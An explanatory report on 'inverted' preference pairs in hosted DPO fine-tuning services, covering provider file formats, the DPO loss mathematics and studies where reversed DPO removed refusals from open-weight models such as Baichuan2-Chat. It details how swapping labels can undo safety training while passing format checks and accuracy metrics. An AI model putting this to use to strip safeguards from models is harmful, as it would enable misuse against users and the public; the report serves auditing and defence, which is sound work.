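# Inverted preference pairs and the safety of preference fine-tuning services

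## What preference fine-tuning services offer and what an inverted pair is

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. A developer such as OpenAI or Google first trains a general model on a very large body of text, then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, usually to suit the model to a narrower job or give it a particular manner. For instance, a bank might fine-tune a model to make a support assistant that sounds like its own staff.

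Many companies that want to fine-tune a model cannot do it themselves, because the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own servers. Several providers therefore sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer builds a file of examples, uploads it, starts a training job and evaluates the result, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes. The provider runs the training on its own machines and serves the tuned model over the internet.

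In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest version, each example is a prompt with one good answer. Preference fine-tuning instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, this trains the model to be more likely to produce preferred responses and less likely to produce rejected ones. It suits qualities that are hard to write down as a rule but easy to recognise when two responses are compared. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* recommends it for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone. The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap in probability between the two responses relative to a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training.

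### Three kinds of pair

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. This training is imprecise and also causes over-refusal, in which models refuse some harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

Customers have ordinary reasons to put refusals into their preference data. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists reducing harmful outputs and building safety guardrails among the uses of preference training, and Microsoft (2026) names safety alongside helpfulness and style. A provider should therefore expect to receive files that contain harmful prompts and also harmful answers, since a pair that teaches refusal needs a rejected answer to contrast with the refusal.

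Three kinds of pair matter here. The table uses placeholders for the text.

| Kind of pair | Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pair | [harmful request] | [refusal] | [harmful answer] |
| Inverted pair | [harmful request] | [harmful answer] | [refusal] |
| Over-refusal pair | [harmless request] | [helpful answer] | [refusal] |

A safety pair and the inverted pair made from it contain the same words, and only the labels differ. Training on safety pairs pushes the model towards refusing harmful requests, while training on inverted pairs pushes it away from refusing. A filter that looks for harmful text and ignores the labels must therefore treat the two alike. If it blocks the inverted pair, it also blocks the customer who is trying to make a model safer.

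An inverted pair also resembles an over-refusal pair, because in both the customer has marked a refusal as the worse response. They differ in whether the prompt is harmful, which is a judgement about meaning on which careful people will sometimes disagree. A provider that rejected every pair in which the refusal is marked as worse would therefore turn away customers who only want the model to stop refusing harmless questions.

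### How the training files mark a preference

OpenAI takes a text file with one example per line. Each example has an `input` field for the prompt, a `preferred_output` field for what OpenAI describes as an ideal response, and a `non_preferred_output` field for a suboptimal one. Swapping the two responses turns a safety pair into an inverted pair, with no other change to the line. Microsoft and the cloud company Together AI use the same names for the two response fields.

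A safety pair and its inverted version differ even less in Google's format. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* specifies that each example contains two completions, with a `score` of 1 for the preferred completion and 0 for the dispreferred one. Inverting a pair only requires swapping these two scores.

Amazon has two formats. For its own Nova models, each response has a `preferenceLabel` of "preferred" or "non-preferred". For open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, AWS's *DPO* specifies the fields `chosen` and `rejected`.

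Providers impose structural rules on these files. Google Cloud requires one preferred and one dispreferred completion in every example, AWS requires exactly two candidates for Nova, and Together AI requires exactly one assistant message on each side. An inverted pair satisfies all these rules, just as a safety pair does, so checking that a file is well formed gives no evidence of whether its pairs are inverted.

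The formats also have no field for the reason behind a preference. This is deliberate, because a preference service is meant to let customers decide which response is better. For the prompt "What is my favorite fruit?", Google's own sample file marks "Apple! Apple! Apple!" as preferred over a plain sentence giving the same answer. Most people would probably choose the plain sentence, but a customer building an excitable character for a children's game might not. Inverted pairs exploit this freedom to choose, so a provider cannot remove the problem by tightening the format.

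Context and file size make the judgement harder. OpenAI trains only on single-turn conversations, but Google and Amazon accept longer ones, along with a system instruction that sets the model's role. Whether a final request is harmful can depend on what came before it, so a reviewer may need the whole conversation to classify the pair. Google Cloud allows up to 10 million text examples in one training file. Most files will be far smaller (AWS recommends at least 1,000 pairs for Nova), but even a thousand pairs is a lot to read for every job, so checking has to be largely automatic.

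### The services and their status in December 2026

Preference fine-tuning of large commercial models is a fairly recent product. On Microsoft's Foundry blog, *Introducing New Fine-tuning Techniques and Capabilities in Azure OpenAI Service* (stevesweetman, 2024) announced a public preview of DPO in December 2024, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025) reported that by July 2025 Microsoft had extended DPO to the whole GPT-4.1 family, including the smallest model, nano. Google first offered preference tuning for two Gemini 2.5 models, according to the forum announcement *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*.

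The table gives the models that each provider has named for preference tuning, with the date of the information, since these lists change often.

| Provider | Models named for preference tuning | As of | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | June 2026 | Closing; nano shut down on 23 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini (nano added in the July 2025 announcement) | July 2025 | Training continues for existing customers until at least April 2027 |
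| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Undated announcement | Service continues; support for newer models unclear |
| AWS, own models | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova Pro | Undated guide | Open |
| AWS, open-weight models | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, given as an example | November 2026 | Open |
| Together AI | No list in its preference-tuning guide | November 2026 | Open |

OpenAI is leaving the business in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's timeline. Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model underneath them, and for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini that date is 14 January 2027. A customer who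 trains a model on the last permitted day can thus expect about eight days of normal service from it. (OpenAI does say that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.)

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its public timeline, but it gave one in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, a post on the blog of the software company Tessl. It said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages do not mention misuse, and it would be a mistake to read the closure as a judgment on the safety of preference data.

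Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and still offers fine-tuning for the same models. In a June 2026 schedule, it told existing customers that they could train GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and the GPT-4.1 family until at least 14 April 2027, and that it would serve the tuned models until October 2027. For everyone else, training was to end when the base models retired, which the schedule then put at 1 and 14 October 2026. If those dates held, Microsoft's service for these models is now closed to new customers too. The dates may have moved, though. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) had given the end of September 2026 as the earliest that GPT-4o training would stop. The schedule covers fine-tuning as a whole and doesn't list DPO separately.

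It is harder to tell which models Google's service now supports. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, which suggests that the service has moved on from the 2.5 models, but sample code is weak evidence of support. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record supervised fine-tuning for several Gemini 3 models during 2026, and reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but contain no matching entry for preference tuning up to 23 November. In May, Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* gave 22 July 2026 as the discontinuation date for that model, which was one of the service's original models.

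OpenAI's exit leaves auditors with one fewer provider to examine, but the safety question remains open at the others. Customers will still be able to fine-tune the same GPT-4.1 models at Microsoft for at least three months after OpenAI accepts its last job.

### What the customer controls and what the provider controls

The customer has complete control over the pairs, subject to whatever checks the provider runs. The customer also chooses some training settings. The one specific to DPO is beta, which governs how close the tuned model stays to the reference model. OpenAI's service accepts values between 0 and 2, with higher values favouring the model's previous behaviour over the new preferences. Google Cloud recommends values between 0.01 and 0.5. Amazon permits 0.001 to 0.5 for Nova and 0.001 to 0.1 for the open-weight models.

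Customers can usually also choose the length of training, measured in epochs, or complete passes through the file. AWS allows 1 to 100 epochs in the version of its service that manages the hardware. Google sets a default based on the dataset's size and lets the customer change it. Both companies let the customer adjust the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the size of the adapter, a small set of added weights that the service can train without changing the original model.

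The provider controls the rest of the process. It picks the base models on offer, writes the training code, and chooses which settings customers can see and the permitted range for each. Customers can therefore set beta only within limits that the provider can change. Amazon's managed version, for instance, exposes some settings and presets the rest, but customers who run their own training jobs on its platform can change them all. The provider can also inspect the file before training, and it decides whether the customer may use the finished model. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

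OpenAI, Google Cloud and Together AI all suggest, at least for some kinds of data, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before running DPO on the resulting model. This advice is sound for ordinary customers, but it means the preferred responses may have shaped the model before the preference job begins. An audit that starts with the DPO file would miss that stage.

Standard training metrics will not help much either. Together reports an "accuracy" figure for each DPO job, which is the share of examples on which training has come to favour the response the customer marked as preferred. Because this measures agreement with the labels, a job using inverted pairs could score very well and look successful to an engineer watching the dashboard.

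Some newer services give the customer much more control over training. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sells access to a training system called Tinker. Its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the customer as supplying the data, the code, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and the rewards. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* likewise has customers write their own training loop for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. These providers cannot count on receiving a file of labelled pairs, so they have to place their safety controls elsewhere.

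### Hostile customers and careless ones

Some customers who upload inverted pairs will be attackers. They want a capable hosted model that answers requests the original would refuse, and they choose their labels to produce one.

But a well-meaning customer can send in the same rows. Google describes preference data as a way to capture signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Suppose a company collects these clicks from its support assistant and turns them into pairs. Users who met a refusal will tend to have clicked thumbs-down, so the refusals end up on the rejected side. Most of the refused prompts will be harmless, which makes those rows over-refusal pairs, but a few will be harmful, and the company will have created inverted pairs without intending to.

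Inverted pairs can also arise by mistake. A company might build a careful set of safety pairs for one provider, then map `chosen` to a score of zero when converting the file for another, which inverts every row. The result may be the worst file a provider could receive, even though the customer was trying to make the model safer.

In a subtler case, the customer's file contains no inverted pairs. The customer trains only on over-refusal pairs to make the model stop refusing harmless requests, but the model may stop refusing harmful ones too.

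The provider should treat a customer who inverted the labels by mistake differently from one who did it on purpose. A company that swapped two columns needs a clear error message and will fix the file, whereas a hostile customer may need to lose access and may try again in a less obvious form. The customer's intent doesn't affect whether the tuned model is fit to release, because if the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, its users can get the same answers from it either way.

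## How the training loss uses a pair and what swapping the labels changes

A preference pair changes a model only through the loss, the number that training reduces. The effect of an inverted pair therefore depends on the loss formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO.

### From preferences to a loss

The starting point is a person choosing between two responses. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), its reward, and that people usually but not always pick the response with the higher reward. The probability that someone prefers response a to response b is

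exp(r(x, a)) / ( exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)) ) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. It turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

Before DPO, developers used such comparisons in two stages. They trained a separate reward model to estimate r, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-reward responses without drifting far from where it started. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y, and p₀(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model. The second stage maximises the average, over prompts and over the responses the model generates, of

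r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

The logarithm is the natural one. The second term is a penalty for making a response more likely than it is under the reference model, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) is impractical because there are so many possible responses.

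Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any model, compared with its reference model, thus implies a reward for every response. When we put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. A separate reward model is therefore no longer needed.

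Call the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻, and let d(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) be the distance that a response has moved in log-probability since training began. The margin m and the loss L for one pair are then

m = β ( d(y⁺) − d(y⁻) )

L = −log σ(m)

Training minimises the average of L over the file. Here σ(m) is the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that a person would make the choice the labels indicate. The derivation assumes that the labels record someone's honest preference. That may be false for a customer's file, and the formula includes no check for it.

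### The update, and the update with the labels swapped

Training adjusts the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is opposite to the gradient. For one pair the gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) · ( ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x) )

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to each of the model's weights. A training step therefore pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The number in front, β σ(−m), is the gradient weight, which sets how strong the push is. It shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already orders as labelled have little influence. This matters in practice: when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weighting, the model could degenerate.

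(Anyone checking an implementation should use the gradient in the main text of their paper. The appendix that derives it writes the loss with the two responses exchanged, which is the very error an auditor would be looking for.)

Swapping the labels exchanges y⁺ and y⁻ everywhere, so m becomes −m. The bracket in the gradient changes sign, so the step pushes down the probability of the originally preferred response and pushes up that of the originally rejected one. The weight changes from β σ(−m) to β σ(m). Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the two weights add up to β.

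Suppose beta is 0.1 and a safety pair is partway through training. The refusal's log-probability has risen by 2, making it about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the harmful answer's has fallen by 18, making it about 66 million times less likely. The gap between the two changes is 20, so the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2.

| | Labels as given | Labels swapped at the same point |
|---|---|---|
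| Margin | 2 | −2 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Gradient weight | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| Direction of the step | Refusal up, harmful answer down | Harmful answer up, refusal down |

The swapped pair produces a gradient about seven times as large as the correct pair does, because the model currently ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the swapped label. The two losses differ by exactly 2, which is the margin.

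In a file that mixes safety pairs with inverted pairs, each safety pair counts for less as the model learns from the safety pairs, while each inverted pair counts for more. Suppose that the same pair appears many times and that 10% of the copies are inverted. The opposing updates cancel when the margin reaches log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the margin stops growing there. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the ideal result of preference training that implies the same balance point. A minority of inverted copies limits how far the safety pairs can move the model but does not reverse their effect. Real files rarely repeat a pair with both labels, so this is only a rough guide to what happens with similar pairs.

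If a customer uploads a file made up entirely of inverted pairs, training starts with a margin of zero because the model still matches its reference model. The loss is 0.693 and the weight 0.05 whichever way the labels point, so an engineer can't tell from the first loss value whether the pairs are inverted. The first step on an inverted pair is the same size as the first step on the safety pair, but in the opposite direction.

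### Is the effect of a swap fixed in advance?

Because the weights add up to beta, swapping a label in a log-linear model changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the margin, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows. In a log-linear model, the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is the list of parameters that training adjusts. The bracket in the gradient then reduces to v = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻), which stays the same throughout training. The gradient is −β σ(−m) v with the correct label and β σ(m) v with the swapped label. Subtracting the first from the second gives βv.

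Each swap shifts the gradient by a vector that stays fixed throughout training. A provider could calculate the length of that vector for every pair before training to learn which swaps would do the most damage, without knowing which labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues build defences on this property.

Language models are not log-linear, so only part of the result applies to them. For any model with a well-defined gradient, a swap still shifts the gradient by β times the bracket, and the length of the shift is the same whichever response is labeled as preferred. But the bracket depends on the model's current weights, so a pair that looks unimportant before training may matter later, and a ranking of pairs made at the start can go out of date.

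Yang and colleagues tested this in a small neural network working on fixed text features, with 30% of the labels flipped. The pairs ranked highest at the start included 40.9% of the flipped ones. Recalculating the ranking every 500 steps in one of their defences, which removes the highest-ranked pairs, raised this to 43.6% by the last update. The drift was modest, but a network with eight hidden units is weak evidence about a large language model. Their guarantees also rely on the loss being bowl-shaped, which it generally isn't in neural networks.

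Another reason not to treat reversed DPO as ordinary DPO run backwards is that only the first step is the exact opposite. After that, the two runs compute their gradients with different weights. Lowering the probability of a short refusal is also a different task from lowering the probability of a long harmful answer, even if the loss scores them alike.

### What beta and the reference model do

OpenAI describes a high beta as the conservative choice, even though a larger beta means a larger weight in the gradient. This makes sense because beta also determines how soon the pushes fade. For the margin to reach 2, the gap between the two responses must reach 200 at a beta of 0.01, 20 at 0.1, and only 4 at 0.5. A high beta therefore produces stronger pushes at first, but they fade sooner. Common training software also rescales its steps to offset the overall size of the gradient, which largely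 cancels the difference in strength, so the main remaining effect of a high beta is that the pushes fade sooner.

Neither effect depends on whether a pair is inverted. A provider that raises the minimum beta restrains harmful training and useful training alike.

The reference model matters because the loss measures how much the two responses' relative probability has changed from that model's, not which response is now more likely. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favors the rejected response by c in log-probability, training reverses the order only once the loss on the pair has fallen to −log σ(βc). Inverted pairs will usually start with the rejected response ahead if the model refuses well, because the refusal is then much more likely than the harmful answer. This is partly because the refusal is shorter, and every extra token lowers the probability of a whole response.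 With c at 50 and beta at 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.0067 before the harmful answer overtakes the refusal.

In practice DPO rarely gets that far. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly. They also found that several well-known preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability less than 60% of the time.

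The theorem is not reassuring about safety, because it only covers which of two particular texts is more likely. In use, the model generates a new response, and its refusals can fail if enough probability shifts from the refusal to any harmful answer, including one that appears nowhere in the file. The finding does help in reading a provider's dashboard, since a pair counts towards Together AI's "accuracy" figure as soon as its margin is positive, even if the rejected response is still more likely.

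### The loss depends only on the gap

In the worked example, the refusal gained 2 and the harmful answer lost 18, which gave a loss of 0.127. The loss would be the same if the refusal had gained 20 and the harmful answer had not moved, or if the refusal had lost 10 and the harmful answer had lost 30. In that last case, the refusal would be about 22,000 times less likely than before training, yet the pair would count as equally well learned.

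Nothing in the formula makes any of these routes easier than the others, but the model's starting point makes it easier to lower probabilities than to raise them. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a response that is already likely has little room to gain, whereas any response can fall almost without limit. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) calculates that, as training proceeds, the loss becomes much more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the preferred response's, with both measured relative to the reference model. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports the same imbalance. Part of it comes from measuring in probabilities, since the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities. An imbalance still appears in training. In a run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's log-probability rose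 slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

For an inverted pair, this means the margin can grow mainly because the refusal becomes less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability the refusal loses goes to other responses. It might go to the harmful answer in the file, a different harmful answer, a differently worded refusal, or nonsense. The loss doesn't determine which, so experiments have to establish what reversed DPO does to a model's refusals.

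### Likelihood displacement

The same looseness can spoil training meant to make a model safer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely on average. The paper calls this benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

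In their simplest experiment, each run trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Both models moved towards the opposite answer even though the labels were correct.

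Their explanation is geometric. A language model picks its next token by comparing a vector that represents the context with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, what they have in common cancels out, and the difference may point in a direction that has little to do with the meaning of either. Any token whose vector lies in that direction gains probability.

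"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" introduces a similarity measure for longer responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the internal vectors that the model produces along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. A count of the differences in wording between the two responses did not predict this loss.

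#### When safety training reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe prompts. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing refusals, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A second model classified the responses as refusals or not. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had instead fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing.

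This result depends on the training data. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs were closer to "No" against "Never" than to a refusal against a compliant answer. Pairs with two responses of the same type also tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. When the researchers trained instead on a more varied set of responses that people had labelled, the preferred responses became more likely and refusals did not drop. They also prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of their own pairs with the lowest scores, or by adding an ordinary supervised term to the loss, though filtering raised refusals more.

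Safety data can weaken a model's refusals even when its labels are correct, and the main danger seems to come from pairs whose two responses are too similar. A customer could create such a file without meaning any harm, by ranking a polite refusal above a curt one.

There is little reason to expect displacement to weaken inverted pairs as well. An inverted pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, and such clear contrasts tend to avoid displacement. Length may also make displacement less likely. Razin and colleagues noticed that pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one. Refusals are usually short and harmful answers long, so a safety pair fits that pattern and its inverted version does not. The point about length is only a conjecture, because none of these studies tested inverted pairs and the human-labelled set caused no displacement.

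#### The dispute over causes and remedies

Later researchers accept that displacement happens but disagree about why. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces it to the downward push on the rejected response, which can lower the probability of both responses and shift probability to whatever response is already most likely. The push also makes models repeat themselves more. For an inverted pair, the most likely alternative to one refusal may well be another refusal, so this mechanism could help the defender, at least early in training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of any constraint on the total probability of the two responses, and adds a term to the loss that conserves this total.

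Other papers also propose changing the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the penalty from which DPO is derived, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on a rejected response depending on how probable the two responses currently are. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) questions filtering out the pairs that cause displacement, and reports better results from keeping them and training on them differently. Its comparison used UltraFeedback, a general dataset about response quality, so it doesn't show that a provider can safely keep such pairs when they involve refusals. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described displacement as a critical problem for DPO and its variants.

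### How well DPO teaches refusal

DPO has a weakness as safety training even without displacement. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that the fading gradient weight applies to the refusal as well as to the harmful answer. In the worked example, the weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.012 although the refusal has gained only 2. Most of the gap comes from suppressing one particular harmful answer, but the gap is now large enough that the loss won't reinforce the refusal much further.

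A comparison of training methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B used a test in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer and the model has to stop. For Llama, the attack succeeded 54.7% of the time before training, 21.0% after DPO, and 7.1% after supervised fine-tuning on refusals. For Gemma, the figures were 34.6%, 6.0% and 1.0%. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned less probability to the words of a refusal than the original model did. On Llama, though, DPO did about as well as supervised fine-tuning against two automated methods of searching for prompts that defeat refusals.

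The training signal also fades for inverted pairs. Once the gap between the harmful answer and the refusal is wide enough, the loss stops reinforcing the harmful answer. This is a poor safeguard. The gap may have widened because the model became less likely to give the refusal, and the fading comes too late to prevent that.

Some projects have had much better results with DPO. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025), DPO towards refusals and safe answers cut the harmful-compliance rate on a set of adversarial prompts from 59.7% to 3.0%. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) was less successful with attacks disguised as harmless requests to use software tools. Before training, no model passed the strictest refusal measure on more than a quarter of the test attacks. After training on 4,410 pairs, the best model passed on only a third. These projects used different models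 and prompts, so we can learn little about DPO alone from the gap between their results.

### The same labels with different results

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, where they applied the same DPO recipe to several models that handle Arabic. They first gave each model supervised training that included refusals, then ran DPO on 10,000 safety pairs and 10,000 over-refusal pairs, with no inverted pairs.

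| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts, before and after DPO | Refusal of harmless prompts, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

After training on correct labels, three of the models refused fewer harmful prompts, and the fourth, Llama, refused more prompts of every kind. The over-refusal pairs may explain some of the drops, since they discourage refusing, but Llama was trained with the same recipe and refused more. The changes are only a few points, and the scores come from an automatic judge that agreed with human reviewers 88.7% of the time. Responses that the judge did not count as refusals were not all harmful, since some were confused or changed the subject.

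Zbib and colleagues also report two Llama runs with a variant of the recipe that paired each harmless prompt with two helpful answers. The runs differed in the intended order of the examples, although the software may have reshuffled them. One model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and 94.9% of harmful ones, while the other refused 74.8% and 89.3%. The labels were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the difference, though chance could explain much of it because there was only one run of each. Correct labels therefore do not guarantee a safe model, and a provider that has verified every label in a file still has to test the trained model.

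## What reversed preferences did to open-weight models

The two studies that most directly tested reversed DPO (DPO run on inverted pairs) used open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their results varied greatly between models.

### An early test on Llama 2 and Baichuan 2

Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, tried several ways of undoing the safety training of four chat models, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama2-Chat and of Baichuan2-Chat, from the Chinese company Baichuan. One method was supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. Another was reversed DPO, which used the same harmful answers as the preferred responses and the models' usual refusals as the rejected ones.

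The researchers then gave each model nearly 2,900 prompts from four test sets, and a version of ChatGPT judged whether each reply was a usable answer. A model's harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts it answers. The table gives this rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions that neither method used for training. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation quality out of 10.

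| Model | Compliance before training | After supervised training on harmful answers | After reversed DPO | MT-Bench, before and after reversed DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 0.77% | 97.88% | 0.77% | 6.70 → 6.41 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 1.92% | 74.42% | 9.42% | 6.97 → 1.77 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 3.65% | 71.73% | 80.38% | 5.76 → 4.91 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | 4.04% | 75.77% | 58.85% | 6.68 → 2.96 |

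Reversed DPO had no measurable effect on the smaller Llama model, which answered four of the 520 prompts both before and after training. Supervised training made the same model answer almost all of them, so it was able to produce harmful answers. On Baichuan2-Chat 7B, reversed DPO did more damage than supervised training on all four test sets and moderately reduced conversation quality.

The 13B Llama model was broken, though its result could pass for a slight weakening of refusals. Its compliance rate rose on AdvBench but fell on two of the other test sets, in one case from 28.84% to 8.72%. In one sample reply that Yi and colleagues print, it repeats a single short sentence. A model in this state scores low on harmful compliance because it can hardly answer anything, so an auditor should always read the compliance rate alongside some measure of quality. Baichuan2-Chat 13B also lost much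 of its conversational ability, but supervised training lowered its MT-Bench score almost as far, to 3.60, so the reversed preferences were probably not the main cause.

AdvBench is the best of the four prompt sets for this comparison. On two of the others, the original models already answered between 27% and 44% of the prompts. One of those sets includes questions about health and personal finance, and the judge had instructions to count any usable answer to a harmless prompt as a success. The fourth set overlapped with the training data.

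The damage also spread beyond the kinds of requests in the training file. Yi and colleagues split the test prompts into two groups by how closely they resembled the training prompts. After reversed DPO, the two groups' compliance rates differed by at most 7 percentage points for three of the four models.

### Why the Llama models resisted

Yi and colleagues suggest that beta may explain the difference. They settled on a larger beta for the Llama models than for the Baichuan models, and a larger beta keeps a model closer to its reference model.

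They did not test this explanation separately. For each model, they tried a grid of three beta values and three learning rates, tracked compliance and general knowledge during training, and reported one combination. The reported runs for the two 7B models differ in both beta and learning rate, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of beta.

The grid results are evidence against the larger beta explaining Llama's resistance. The grid included Llama runs at the smaller betas chosen for Baichuan, and no combination brought either Llama model near Baichuan's compliance rates, although one run on the 13B Llama model failed numerically. Llama's resistance may instead be why the larger beta was chosen, if smaller values damaged the model without making it comply.

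Baichuan was also easier to shift by other methods. Supervised training on ordinary, harmless helpful answers raised Baichuan2-Chat 7B from 3.65% to 32.31% on AdvBench but moved Llama2-Chat 7B only from 0.77% to 1.54%. Hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked well on Baichuan but mostly failed on Llama. This suggests that the two families differ in how firmly their original training established refusal, and that the difference is not limited to reversed DPO.

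In an appendix, Yi and colleagues look for the cause inside the models, in an analysis they call preliminary. Before the reversed training, the harmful answers were much less improbable under Baichuan2-Chat 7B than under the other three models. This fits the mathematics of DPO, because a harmful answer whose probability starts closer to the refusal's needs a smaller increase to match it. But Baichuan2-Chat 13B did not start with this smaller gap, and reversed DPO still took it to 58.85%. The harmful answers also produced their largest gradients in different layers of the two model families.

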